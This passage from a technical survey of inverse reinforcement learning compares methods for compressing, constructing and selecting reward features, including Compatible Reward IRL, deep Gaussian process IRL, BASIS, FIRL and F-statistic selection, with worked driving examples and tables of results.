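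A reward over |S| states and |A| actions has |S|·|A| entries, and a reduction of this kind can remove |S| of them. Let a₀ be a reference action available in every state, such as steering to the middle lane. Let h(s) be the discounted reward the driver would collect by taking a₀ forever from state s, so that h(s) = R(s, a₀) + γE[h(s′)], where s′ is the next state. Adding γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to the reward of every action leaves the best policy unchanged, as explained in the discussion of reward ambiguity. It also makes the reward of a₀ zero in every state, so those |S| entries no longer need fitting.

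With five actions this saves one fifth, much less than Vernaza and Bagnell's reduction from 123 numbers to two. The construction can also make a simple reward complicated. If the true reward is a single penalty on collisions, h depends on the speed and position of every nearby car, and so does the new reward. The two rewards are guaranteed to lead to the same behaviour only under the transition probabilities used to compute h. Any stronger compression requires assumptions about the reward or the expert.

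### Compatible Reward IRL

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert's policy is the best one within some family of policies. Their method needs recorded states and actions, and a policy model π(a|s) whose action probabilities depend smoothly on k parameters θ. It does not need a feature list or transition probabilities, or have to solve intermediate reinforcement-learning problems.

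Let J(θ) be the value of the policy with parameters θ. Let d(s,a) be the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, and Q(s,a) the discounted reward it collects after doing so. The policy gradient theorem gives

∇J(θ) = Σ d(s,a) · ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s,a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. At the best θ this gradient is zero, so each parameter supplies one linear equation that Q must satisfy. The procedure builds on these equations.

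1. Fit the policy model to the recorded actions, and estimate d by counting discounted visits.
2. Find a set of functions that spans all solutions Q of the k equations. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of the eigenvector calculation in PCA, does this.
3. Turn each solution into a reward feature by subtracting its average over the policy's actions in the same state. This gives Q(s,a) − V(s), called the advantage, which is the original reward shaped with h = V.
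4. Make the features perpendicular and of length 1, so that their sizes are comparable.
5. For each feature, estimate the Hessian of J, the matrix of its second derivatives. Discard the feature if the expert's policy sits at a saddle point, and flip its sign if the policy sits at a minimum.
6. Add up the diagonal of each remaining Hessian to get its trace, and set the weights to ω = −tr/‖tr‖, where tr lists the traces.

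Step 6 favours rewards under which even a small departure from the expert's policy sharply reduces the expected return. If two features have traces −3 and −4, their weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Metelli and colleagues also considered exact versions of this criterion, but optimising them is too slow for almost all real problems.

For example, suppose a driver makes one decision, to move left, stay or move right, and does each a third of the time. The policy model has a single parameter θ, a bias towards one side, and gives the three actions probabilities proportional to e^θ, 1 and e^−θ. The driver's θ is 0, and the gradient vanishes there only if Q(left) = Q(right). After step 3 the only feature left is (1, −2, 1), up to scale. With this feature as the reward, a bias to either side would raise the driver's total reward, so θ = 0 is a minimum. Step 5 therefore flips the sign and returns (−1, 2,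 −1), which rewards staying in lane.

But this driver changes lanes two times out of three. The inferred reward favours staying only because no policy in the model stays more than a third of the time, so the driver appears to be staying as much as possible. With a second parameter for the probability of staying, the equations would make all three values of Q equal, and step 3 would return a reward of zero. The same happens whenever the policy model is fully flexible and the expert takes each action some of the time. The choice of policy model therefore restricts which rewards can be inferred, much as a feature list does in other methods. Metelli and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more parameters rule out more rewards but risk overfitting, while fewer encourage generalisation.

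The method also compresses little. Step 2 starts with one dimension for every visited state-action pair and removes at most k of them. If an hour of driving yields 36,000 distinct pairs and the policy has 50 parameters, at least 35,950 candidate functions remain. The later steps combine the features made from these functions into one reward, but they do not produce a short list that a person could inspect or rate.

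Metelli and colleagues gave the method 100 demonstrations of the Taxi problem, where an agent collects and delivers passengers on a grid. A standard learning algorithm improved faster with the recovered reward than with the true one. Maximum-entropy IRL, given the same features, produced a reward that was much slower to learn from. With 20 demonstrations each, learning was also faster with the recovered reward than with the true one in a one-dimensional control problem and in a task where a car has to get up a hill. In the hill task, the expert acted at random 10% of the time.

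Learning can be faster with the recovered reward than with the true one because an advantage indicates immediately whether an action was better than the policy's average, while a true reward may arrive many steps later. The second-order criterion also selects for steepness. The results therefore show that the recovered reward is a good training signal in the environment where the expert was recorded, but not that it is close to the true reward. In the conference's published reviews of *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one referee doubted that the reward would generalise if the dynamics or the available actions changed, and asked what the method did beyond copying the expert. The referee also noted that in Taxi the method used the same policy model that had generated the data, which could explain its lead over direct copying.

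Two later papers co-written by Metelli address the ambiguity and transfer problems. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) measures how well each candidate reward explains the expert, rather than only judging whether it does. It compares the expert's value under that reward with the highest value any policy could reach, and a smaller gap means a more compatible reward. This allows for an imperfect expert, but a reward of zero everywhere also has a gap of zero, so compatibility alone cannot identify the true reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes using a centroid, a central representative of the candidates, as the reward for a new environment.

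### Learning the features and the reward together

PCA fixes the features before IRL begins, so a poor fit to the expert's actions cannot send the features back for revision. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, train both at once. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A covariance function specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs should agree, and a common choice is

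k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−ξ‖x − x′‖²/2)

so that nearby inputs get similar outputs. Earlier work had used one such process to map measurements directly to rewards. That works badly when similar measurements go with very different rewards, so Jin and colleagues put another layer in between.

The inputs are the demonstrations, the transition probabilities, and a table X with one row of measurements for each state. A set of Gaussian processes maps each row of X to a row of latent features B. The model adds a little noise to B to get D, and another Gaussian process maps D to the rewards r. Maximum-entropy IRL then gives the probability of each recorded action as exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where Q and V are computed from r. Because every step is differentiable, training can use errors in predicting the expert's actions to adjust the latent features as well as the reward.

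The exact probability of the demonstrations requires an integral over all possible latent features and rewards, which nobody can compute. Jin and colleagues maximise a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

log p(demonstrations | X) ≥ L_M + L_G − L_KL + L_B − constant

L_M measures how well the model predicts the expert's actions. L_G and L_KL keep the reward and the latent features close to smooth functions that are likely under the Gaussian processes, and L_B penalises uncertainty about the latent features. The constant depends on the noise level. The model summarises each layer with K representative points, which reduces the number of operations from the order of n³ to nK² for n states. With 10,000 states and 100 points, that is 100 million operations instead of a trillion.

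The table X includes states the expert never visited, so the collision column is no longer constant. If a driver repeatedly avoids an action that would lead to a crash, L_M rises when the model gives the crash a low reward. Increasing L_M can therefore make the latent features represent collisions, even though no demonstration contains one.

Jin and colleagues' hardest test, called binary world, is a grid of cells coloured red or blue at random. A cell is worth +1 if its 3-by-3 neighbourhood contains four blue cells, −1 if it contains five, and 0 otherwise. The nine measurements for each cell are the colours in its neighbourhood. PCA cannot usefully reduce them, because independent random colours vary equally in every direction and the effective dimensionality is about nine. The distance between two neighbourhoods is also a poor guide to reward. Changing one cell from red to blue can turn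 a reward of +1 into −1, while two neighbourhoods with four blue cells each can differ in eight of the nine positions and have the same reward.

With 128 demonstrations, the deep model's reward map was the closest to the true one. States with equal rewards were mixed together in the original measurements but formed clear clusters in the latent features. The single-layer Gaussian process also produced a satisfactory policy on the training grid, but the deep model did much better on a new grid without demonstrations. In a highway simulation, the goal was to drive fast but stay at or below twice the traffic's speed when a police car was within two car lengths. The deep model again came closest to the best possible value, and with 64 demonstrations it was the least likely to speed near the police.

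The reward maps are more direct evidence than policy performance, because they compare the learned reward with the true one cell by cell. But the method needs transition probabilities and a full list of states, so all these tests used small, discretised worlds. Jin and colleagues chose Gaussian processes over ordinary deep networks so that the method would need less data.

### Taking features from earlier tasks

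A learner with experience of other goals in the same environment has some idea of what a goal there might involve. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, turn this into a method called BASIS, which relies on successor features. A successor feature is the expected discounted total of a feature after taking action a in state s and then following the policy:

ψ(s,a) = E[Σ γᵗ φₜ | start with s and a]

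The successor features ψ(s,a) are the feature expectations from a given starting state and first action, and averaging them over the policy's starting states and first actions gives μ(π). If the reward is w·φ, then Q(s,a) = w·ψ(s,a). The features and successor features can therefore be learned in advance, so only a short vector w has to be inferred for each new expert.

In the first stage, an agent practises K tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the true rewards. The tasks share the same states and dynamics but have different rewards. A neural network learns one set of features φ for all the tasks and a separate weight vector w for each, so that φ·w matches the observed reward. It also learns ψ by making ψ at each step equal φ plus γ times ψ at the next step.

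In the second stage, the agent watches an expert with an unfamiliar goal and sees no rewards. It starts w at the average of the K weight vectors and keeps φ fixed. It adjusts w and ψ to make the expert's actions more probable, where an action's probability is proportional to exp(w·ψ(s,a)). Suppose φ counts steps in the left lane and γ is 0.9. Staying left forever gives ψ = 10, and leaving for good gives 0. A driver who chooses to stay 88% of the time implies a weight of 0.2, because e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. The agent keeps enforcing consistency between φ and ψ because the new expert's policy may differ from any it practised.

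This compression keeps the features that distinguish the practice tasks' rewards, whether or not they vary in the demonstrations. An agent learning to drive in a simulator will crash, and if the tasks penalise crashing, φ has to represent it. But if no practice task rewards or penalises passing close to lorries, φ need not represent that.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS on picking fruit in a grid, driving on a highway and driving at a roundabout. The driving rewards combined a target speed, a target distance to the car in front, a preferred lane and collision avoidance. BASIS matched or beat the best performance of each competing method with about a third of the demonstrations. On the highway, where the expert preferred the left lane, BASIS stayed in that lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the best competing method.

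According to the abstract, BASIS infers rewards accurately from fewer than 100 trajectories, where accuracy means low error in predicting the reward. On fruit picking, its error after 100 demonstrations was lower than the other methods' error after 1,000, and on the highway it beat them after a single demonstration. But the comparison favours BASIS because it learned the reward's scale during practice. A method that has never seen a reward value cannot know the scale, since behaviour does not determine it.

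Performing well required far more data. On fruit picking, the learned policy's best result, reached with 10,000 demonstrations, was still 15 short of the expert's total of 40. The new goal was also fairly easy to express because it mixed goals the agent had already trained on. Each practice task had rewarded one type of fruit, and the expert wanted 80% red and 20% orange.

When Abdulhai and colleagues removed the practice stage, the method still equalled or beat the three competitors on fruit picking and the highway, but it did poorly at the roundabout, the most complex of the three environments. So successor features explain part of the advantage, and practice matters most in the hardest environment. The main limitation Abdulhai and colleagues name is that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to the expert's goal.

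Demonstrations of several tasks can replace practice with known rewards. Gui and Doshi's 2025 method, TraIRL, learns an abstract reward from experts in two or more instances of a domain, and they test it in another instance. Its 2026 successor, ConTraIRL, separates the physical conditions from the goal so that it can recombine them. Suppose the experts drove to the exit on a dry road and stayed in lane on a wet one. To get a reward for driving to the exit on a wet road, Gui and colleagues take the average expert vector for "wet" from the second set of demonstrations and the one for "exit" from the first. A state's reward then depends, as before, on how closely its vectors align with these averages. The demonstrations must include each condition and each goal, but not the particular combination.

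### Rewards that change over time

A single expert can also provide something like several tasks, if the expert's priorities shift. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent whose reward may differ at each of T time steps. They write these rewards as the columns of a matrix, with one row for each pair of state and action. The matrix has rank K if K fixed features are enough to build every column:

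rₜ(s,a) = α₁ₜu₁(s,a) + … + α_Kₜu_K(s,a)

The weights α change over time while the features u stay fixed, so assuming low rank means assuming that the expert always cares about the same few things and changes only how much each one counts. In a five-by-five grid with five actions and 50 time steps, the full matrix has 6,250 entries. A rank-two matrix can be described with 250 feature values and 100 weights.

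Nobody needs to list the features, because the expert's policy limits the possible matrices. In the maximum-entropy model log πₜ(a|s) = Qₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s), and Qₜ(s,a) = rₜ(s,a) + γE[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]. Combining the two gives

rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) + Vₜ(s) − γE[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Any choice of the functions V that equals zero at the end gives a reward that explains the policy perfectly. This equation describes the entire ambiguity, and it is linear in the unknowns r and V. Shehab and colleagues look for the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies it. Minimising rank is very hard, so they instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem. The columns of the solution span the features.

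Shehab and colleagues tested this on an agent in a grid that valued two cells, home and water, by amounts that drifted over time. The method recovered both features more cleanly than an earlier method for changing rewards. But many pairs of features span the same plane, so they had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. A designer without the true features would recover the right plane but wouldn't know which features in it represent home and water.

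They also computed policies from the learned rewards for two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that trap the agent. The table gives the log-likelihood of the behaviour that is optimal under the true reward, and higher is better.

| Source of the policy | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
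| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with a constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one in both grids. With barriers, the agent would have done better to keep its old policy than to learn from either competing reward. The referee wanted this kind of transfer test for Compatible Reward IRL. However, each method learned its reward from the expert's exact policy, which demonstrations can only approximate.

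Another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly how much data a good approximation takes. The reward was assumed to change rarely, and the algorithm looked for the explanation with the fewest switches. The true reward switched five times. The algorithm found about one switch on average from 200,000 demonstrations and three or four from a million, and it needed eight million to find all five. It has to estimate the action probabilities separately for each state and time step, and when those estimates are uncertain, it selects an explanation with fewer switches.

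A low-rank prior also does not separate a constant reward into its components. If a driver's priorities never change, all the columns are identical and the rank is one, so the single recovered feature is the whole reward, with lane, gap and collisions still mixed together.

### What each method needs

| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics | Other tasks | Knowledge of the expert's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
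| Metelli and colleagues | None | None | A differentiable model fitted to recorded actions |
| Jin and colleagues | Transition probabilities for all states | None | Recorded actions |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | A simulator for practice | Several, with known rewards | Recorded actions |
| Gui and colleagues | An environment the learner can act in | Demonstrations under several labelled conditions and goals | Recorded expert states |
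| Shehab and colleagues | Transition probabilities for all states | None, but the reward must change over time | Action probabilities for every state and time step |

A differentiable policy is the easiest of these to obtain. Any log that includes the driver's steering and braking is enough to fit one, although the choice of model can strongly affect the answer, as in the lane-changing example. Transition probabilities are available for small grids and board games, where the designer knows the rules, but on a real highway they depend on what the other drivers will do. A driving simulator can generate next states without giving their probabilities, which suits BASIS and ConTraIRL better than methods that need the full table of transition probabilities.

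Other tasks are often available in robotics and simulation, where one machine does many jobs. But someone has to write the known rewards for the practice tasks, and a designer who includes a collision penalty has already identified the feature that PCA would have lost. The designer still doesn't have to know how much the new expert cares about that feature. If the only data is a log of one driver on one road, Compatible Reward IRL is the only method in the table that can run without further information, but it also leaves the most candidate features.

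## Building and selecting features from a list of candidates

The compression methods described so far produce features that are hard to interpret. A principal component usually gives some weight to nearly every column of the log, and the only description of a neural network's latent feature is the network itself. A designer who wants to check a learned reward, or correct it by hand, would rather see a feature like "driving fast with a police car nearby". Such features can be obtained by starting from a long list of candidates that people understand, then keeping the useful ones or combining them by simple rules. Someone still has to supply the list, but it can contain many irrelevant entries.

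### Growing features with a regression tree

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, a method that combines candidate features using "and" and "not". FIRL takes a large collection of component features, such as "the speed is 3" or "a police car is within two car lengths", along with the demonstrations and the transition probabilities. It starts with no reward features and alternates between two calculations.

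1. Fit a reward. A quadratic program, which minimises a squared error under linear constraints, gives every state its own reward value. The constraints make the demonstrated actions optimal. The squared error measures how far the values lie from anything the current features can express.
2. Fit a regression tree to those values. The tree predicts a state's reward from a series of yes-or-no questions about component features. Each leaf becomes a reward feature, equal to 1 for the states that reach it and 0 for all others. These features replace the current ones in step 1.

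A state reaches a leaf only if it satisfies every test on the path there, so each leaf is a logical conjunction of component features, some of them negated. Suppose step 1 assigns a reward of 1 to slow driving whether or not police are near, 4 to fast driving on a clear road, and −6 to fast driving near police. A tree can fit these values exactly, but no weighted sum of "fast" and "police near" can, because driving fast adds 3 on a clear road and subtracts 7 near police.

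A standard regression tree splits on whichever feature leaves the smallest squared error. If the four situations are equally common, the squared errors add up to 54 before any split, 29 after splitting on police and 50 after splitting on speed. The tree therefore splits on police first, then on speed in both branches, and ends with four leaves. Two of them, slow with police and slow without, have the same value, so splitting on speed first would have needed only three leaves. The tree is still easy to check, because a person can follow a prediction from the root to a leaf. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, give this as the reason for preferring decision trees to neural networks in applications such as medicine.

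### Highway tests and boosting

In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine and colleagues wanted to learn a reward that would work in a new environment with the same component features, so they trained on one stretch of simulated highway and tested on another. They used a "lawful" expert, who avoided speeding in the right lane, and an "outlaw" expert, who drove fast except near police cars. They compared their method, FIRL, with Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum margin planning (MMP). A supplement adds a comparison with MMPBoost, which Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues introduced in 2007.

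MMPBoost also builds new features from old ones. It fits a linear reward, computes the best path under that reward, and trains a classifier to distinguish the states on this path from those on the demonstrated path. It then adds the classifier's output as a feature and fits the reward again. Levine and colleagues used decision trees of depth five as classifiers. The table shows their results for the lawful driver.

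| Method | Mispredicted actions | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

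FIRL mispredicted only slightly fewer actions than MMP, but its lead in the other two columns is large. The MMP driver soon slowed to speed 1, the slowest available, while the FIRL driver stayed close to the expert's average speed. Results for the outlaw were similar. However, both experts followed rules that combine conditions, and the two linear methods could only weight the component features separately. The test therefore shows that conjunctions help when the true reward contains them, which may not be the case for real drivers.

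Boosting did not improve on MMP because it kept all the irrelevant features it started with. Levine and colleagues tried to improve its results by starting with a single feature they already knew to be relevant, "the speed is 1". The resulting driver matched the lawful expert's average speed to three decimals but sometimes sped in the right lane, which that expert avoided. They attribute FIRL's advantage to its reward-fitting step, which considers every state, while each MMPBoost classifier compares only two paths. Considering every state also means FIRL needs a full model of the environment.

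### Inferring how many features there are

Because each state reaches exactly one leaf, FIRL cannot add up the effects of separate features. If a driver dislikes rain, darkness and lorries independently, a tree needs eight leaves to represent what a weighted sum represents with three weights. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2013) let several conjunctions apply to the same state and infer from the demonstrations how many to use.

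With M component features there are up to 3^M conjunctions, since each component can appear, appear negated, or be absent. Choi and Kim use the Indian buffet process as a probability distribution over lists of conjunctions. In this process, the component features are customers at a buffet and the conjunctions are the dishes they choose. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. Customer i then takes each existing dish with a probability equal to the number of earlier customers who took it, divided by i, and adds α/i new dishes on average. The expected number of conjunctions is therefore α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), or about four with α = 1 and the 31 component features of Choi and Kim's highway test.

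The algorithm then repeatedly proposes a small change, such as negating a component, starting a new conjunction or adjusting a weight. It tends to keep changes that make the expert's actions more probable. Calculating that probability requires the best policy's values under the changed reward, so the algorithm must solve many decision problems.

In a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects, Choi and Kim set the true reward to +1 within three cells of colour 1 and two cells of colour 2, and −2 near colour 1 but not colour 2. Everything else was worth 0. FIRL produced 21 features and the Bayesian method four:

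| Weight | Learned feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | near colour 1, not near colour 2, and within nine cells of colour 3 |
| 0.51 | not within nine cells of colour 3 |

The learned reward includes both conjunctions from the true reward, with the right signs. But the learned penalty changes from −11.02 far from colour 3 to −18.82 near it, although colour 3 should have no effect. The readable form makes this mistake easy to find, and a designer who knew that colour 3 was irrelevant could delete the last two rows.

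The Bayesian method also lost less value than FIRL in this grid and on the highway. It did about as well as the single-layer Gaussian process in the grid and slightly worse on the highway. When the expert in the grid sometimes acted at random, the Bayesian method did better than both.

Choi and Kim also applied the method to 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis. It predicted 48.7% of the route distance correctly, compared with 46.9% for a Bayesian method with one weight per component feature. The gain from conjunctions is about two percentage points, and the standard errors of the two figures are 0.7 and 0.9. Maximum-entropy IRL predicted 42.8% correctly, and weights set from how often the taxis used each kind of road, without IRL, gave 43.4%.

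Some of the learned taxi features are easy to interpret, such as a hard left turn, which has the largest penalty (−2.40). Others are harder to interpret, such as the −0.21 penalty for a road that is not below 20 mph, not two-lane and not one-way. Even when the terms in a conjunction are familiar, a driver may not recognise the combination as a reason for choosing a route.

### FIRL in other researchers' tests

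In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) compared two methods of their own with FIRL and several others. Unlike the other methods, their two were not given the transition probabilities. FIRL did well on a 32-by-32 grid with 64 reward features. Their methods came close, and one slightly outperformed FIRL when there were few demonstrations. Most of the features indicated whether a coordinate was below some value, and the reward depended on regions in two corners. A corner region is a conjunction of two such conditions, so the task suited FIRL particularly well.

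In blackjack, with 14 features, FIRL was the best of the existing methods, but one of the new methods beat it. In tic-tac-toe, it failed completely against both a random and an optimal opponent. Tossou and Dimitrakakis do not explain why. A missing candidate feature is an unlikely cause, because the features included each player's number of completed lines, and completing a line wins the game.

### Squares and products as candidates

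FIRL's component features require someone to choose thresholds, such as two car lengths for a police car. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate their candidates mechanically. They take every state variable, its square, and its product with every other variable. With d variables this gives

d + d(d + 1)/2

candidates, or 14 for four variables and 1,325 for fifty.

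These candidates, like kernel PCA features, can represent a preference for the middle lane. With lanes numbered 1 to 3, the reward is −(lane − 2)², which equals −lane² + 4·lane − 4. Products can also represent short conjunctions. If "fast" and "police near" are each 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when both are true.

Baimukashev and colleagues justify the list with a short proof. Write s for the vector of state variables. Matching the averages of all candidates means that the expert and the learner have the same E[s] and the same E[ssᵀ], where ssᵀ is the table of all squares and products. The covariance matrix is

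Cov(s) = E[ssᵀ] − E[s]E[s]ᵀ

Both terms on the right agree, so the covariances agree too. The learner therefore visits states with the expert's mean and covariance.

Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ in important ways. For example, an expert driver might keep a gap of 5 metres to the car ahead half the time and 15 metres the other half, which gives a mean of 10 and a variance of 25. A learner that keeps a gap of 12.5 metres 80% of the time and touches the car ahead the other 20% has the same mean and variance. Any quadratic function of the gap therefore has the same average for both drivers. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that adding higher powers would match the distributions more closely, but each extra power makes the list of candidate features much longer.

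### Ranking the candidates

Baimukashev and colleagues shorten the list of candidate features before fitting any weights. In maximum-entropy IRL, the log-probability of a path is its reward minus a constant, so a feature that contributes to the reward should help predict how probable each demonstrated path is. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Estimate how densely the demonstrations cover the neighbourhood of each state. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bell curve on every recorded state and averaging the curves.
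2. Give each run a label, the sum of the log densities of its states.
3. Add up each candidate feature along each run.
4. Compute an F-statistic for each candidate, which measures how well its totals alone predict the labels.
5. Keep the candidates with the highest F-statistics and fit their weights by maximum-entropy IRL, with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm computing each new policy.

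For n runs and a correlation r between totals and labels, the F-statistic is

F = (n − 2) · r² / (1 − r²)

With 200 runs, a correlation of 0.5 gives F = 66 and a correlation of 0.1 gives F = 2. Calculating the scores is fast because the time grows in proportion to the number of candidates. The scores could also serve as importance ratings.

Testing each candidate alone can miss features that work only together. Suppose each run is a single step by the driver who likes the middle lane, and the lane frequencies follow the maximum-entropy formula. The lane number is then uncorrelated with the label, because the driver visits the left and right lanes equally often. The squared lane number has a correlation of only −0.19 with the label, or F ≈ 7 over 200 runs. But together the two reproduce the reward exactly. Subtracting the average lane before squaring solves this case, because the squared deviation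 predicts the label perfectly on its own.

### Results on three control tasks

Baimukashev and colleagues tested the procedure on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright (Pendulum), and swinging a two-link arm above a certain height (Acrobot). Their experts were reinforcement-learning policies trained on the true reward. The table gives the true reward each learned policy collected, averaged over ten test runs. Higher values are better.

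| Features used for IRL | CartPole | Pendulum | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by F-statistic | 454.9 | −216.8 | −134.6 |
| All candidates | 114.7 | −220.8 | −132.3 |
| Hand-picked | 92.9 | −214.1 | −500.0 |
| Linear (state variables only) | 8.4 | −467.8 | −500.0 |
| Random selection | 8.4 | −846.9 | −499.8 |
| No IRL: trained on the true reward | 500.0 | −157.0 | −73.5 |

CartPole is the only task where selecting features clearly beat keeping every candidate. In Pendulum the difference is four points, while the benchmark policy's scores have a standard deviation of 89. In Acrobot, keeping every candidate did slightly better. The paper doesn't report the spread of the learned policies' scores, so we can't draw conclusions from differences this small.

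The comparison with linear features is more decisive because of the tasks. A pole is upright when its angle is zero, and a reward that is linear in the angle cannot peak there. Hand-picked features did well only in Pendulum, although Baimukashev and colleagues refined them by trial and error.

Baimukashev and colleagues conclude that their method reaches benchmark results in all three tasks. This conclusion is fair for CartPole and arguable for Pendulum. But in Acrobot, which subtracts one point per step until the arm gets high enough, the learned policy took about 135 steps and the benchmark about 74.

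In Pendulum and Acrobot, the states visited under the selected features were also considerably closer to the expert's than those visited under all candidates, measured by the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other). A shorter feature list may improve imitation even when the score does not change. Baimukashev and colleagues suspect that the full list picks up chance correlations.

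### Whether state density reveals reward

The ranking assumes that an expert's runs pass through common states because the expert wants to be there. This is reasonable for a policy that balances a pole, since it spends nearly all its time in the target position. But starting conditions and dynamics also determine which states are common.

Suppose a driver doesn't choose or care about the weather, makes four out of five trips on dry roads, and drives the same way in the wet. Every wet state is then a quarter as dense as its dry counterpart, which lowers its log density by log 4 ≈ 1.39. Over 100 steps, this makes the label of a wet trip 139 lower than that of the same trip on dry roads. Wetness therefore gets an enormous F-statistic even though it doesn't matter to the driver.

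The later weight fitting does not correct this error. No policy can change the weather, so wetness has the same expected total under every policy, and the gradient for its weight is zero apart from sampling noise. The weight therefore stays close to its random starting value between −1 and 1. This does not harm the learned driving, but wetness takes the place of a useful feature, and anyone reading the reward would conclude that the driver likes or dislikes rain.

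Run length causes a related problem, because the labels and the feature totals are both sums over steps. Acrobot runs vary in length because they end as soon as the arm reaches the target. A squared variable is never negative, so its total grows with the length of the run and can correlate with the label for that reason alone.

Maximum-entropy IRL does not require this use of state density. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) describes the framework as fitting a reward and a value function that are consistent with each other and make the observed actions as likely as possible. The relevant evidence is what the driver does in the rain, not how often it rains.

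Selection by density also has PCA's problem with collisions. If no run contains a collision, the collision count is always zero and cannot correlate with the labels, so the procedure will not select it, however long the candidate list is.

### The follow-up on simulated robots

Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, changed the labels in ways that reduce some of these problems. They replaced the product of separate state densities with the density of the first state and of each transition:

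log P(run) = log P(s₁) + Σ [log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)]

In the weather example, a wet start still carries a penalty of 1.39, but a wet state that follows another wet state adds no penalty, so the gap between wet and dry trips falls from 139 to 1.39. But the environment still affects the labels. The next state is less predictable on ice, so the transition density is lower even if the driver steers exactly as on a dry road.

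The follow-up also added runs by a poorly trained policy and gave them labels drawn from the lowest tenth of the expert range. Like adding crashing drivers to the PCA table, this can bring back a collision feature if the poor policy crashes. Standardising the state variables before selection deals with the lane-number problem above.

The candidates now included products of three variables. This gave 1,139 candidates for a simulated robot with 17 state variables, and Baimukashev and colleagues ranked them using 150 expert runs. The density of that robot's transitions is defined over 34 dimensions, and kernel density estimates become much less reliable as dimensions are added.

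The experiments tested the method on four simulated robots that have to move forward. One baseline was AIRL, an adversarial method that trains a neural network to distinguish the expert from the learner and derives the reward from that network.

| Robot | Selected features | Linear | Hand-picked | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,514 | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 3,108 | 1,157 | 1,233 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
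| Hopper | 2,110 | 1,222 | 975 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| Ant | 2,236 | 1,681 | 1,095 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The selected features did best by a wide margin in Walker2d and Hopper, reaching about 73% of the expert's return. In HalfCheetah, they beat AIRL by about 5%. In Ant, the scores for selected and linear features each have a spread of about 1,000, so it is uncertain which of the two is better. The follow-up did not test a reward with all candidates, so its results don't show whether CartPole was the exception or selection usually beats keeping all of them.

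Over 150 expert runs of HalfCheetah, the total learned reward and the total true reward had a correlation of 0.78. This is good agreement for a method without access to the true reward, but because all the runs came from the expert, the correlation doesn't show how the learned reward would score bad behaviour.

### Readability and compactness

A short list of features can still be hard to interpret. Five principal components of fifty measurements need only five reward weights, but the components contain 250 coefficients. Five selected candidates also need five weights, but in the follow-up's scheme each candidate involves at most three measurements. Principal components have the advantage when the same cause affects many noisy measurements. If thirty sensors respond to road roughness, one principal component can average out their noise, while a selection method has to keep many near-duplicates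 or rely on a few noisy sensors. Ranking by F-statistic makes this worse, because near-duplicates get similar scores and can fill the list.

The HalfCheetah reward is a readable formula, so people can edit it more directly than a neural network. It has 12 weights, compared with 609 parameters in the adversarial network. The largest weight, 1.59, is on forward velocity, which is also the main component of the true reward. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled this weight, the robot's average velocity rose from 0.12 to 0.17. Halving the original weight lowered the velocity to 0.09. The spreads overlap, but both changes went in the expected direction.

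Other terms are harder to interpret. Baimukashev and colleagues read a negative weight on one joint's angular velocity as matching the true reward's penalty on high torque. However, that variable appears in the formula only multiplied by forward velocity, and the method standardises both. The term therefore penalises high joint velocity when the robot moves faster than average and rewards it when the robot moves slower.

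## Obtaining importance ratings from data and from people

After compressing the measurements or selecting a short list of features, a designer still has to decide how much each feature matters. A feature can affect the reward strongly because its weight is large or because it varies a lot between the available options. Different importance ratings measure the weight, the variation, or a mixture of the two.

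### Share of variance

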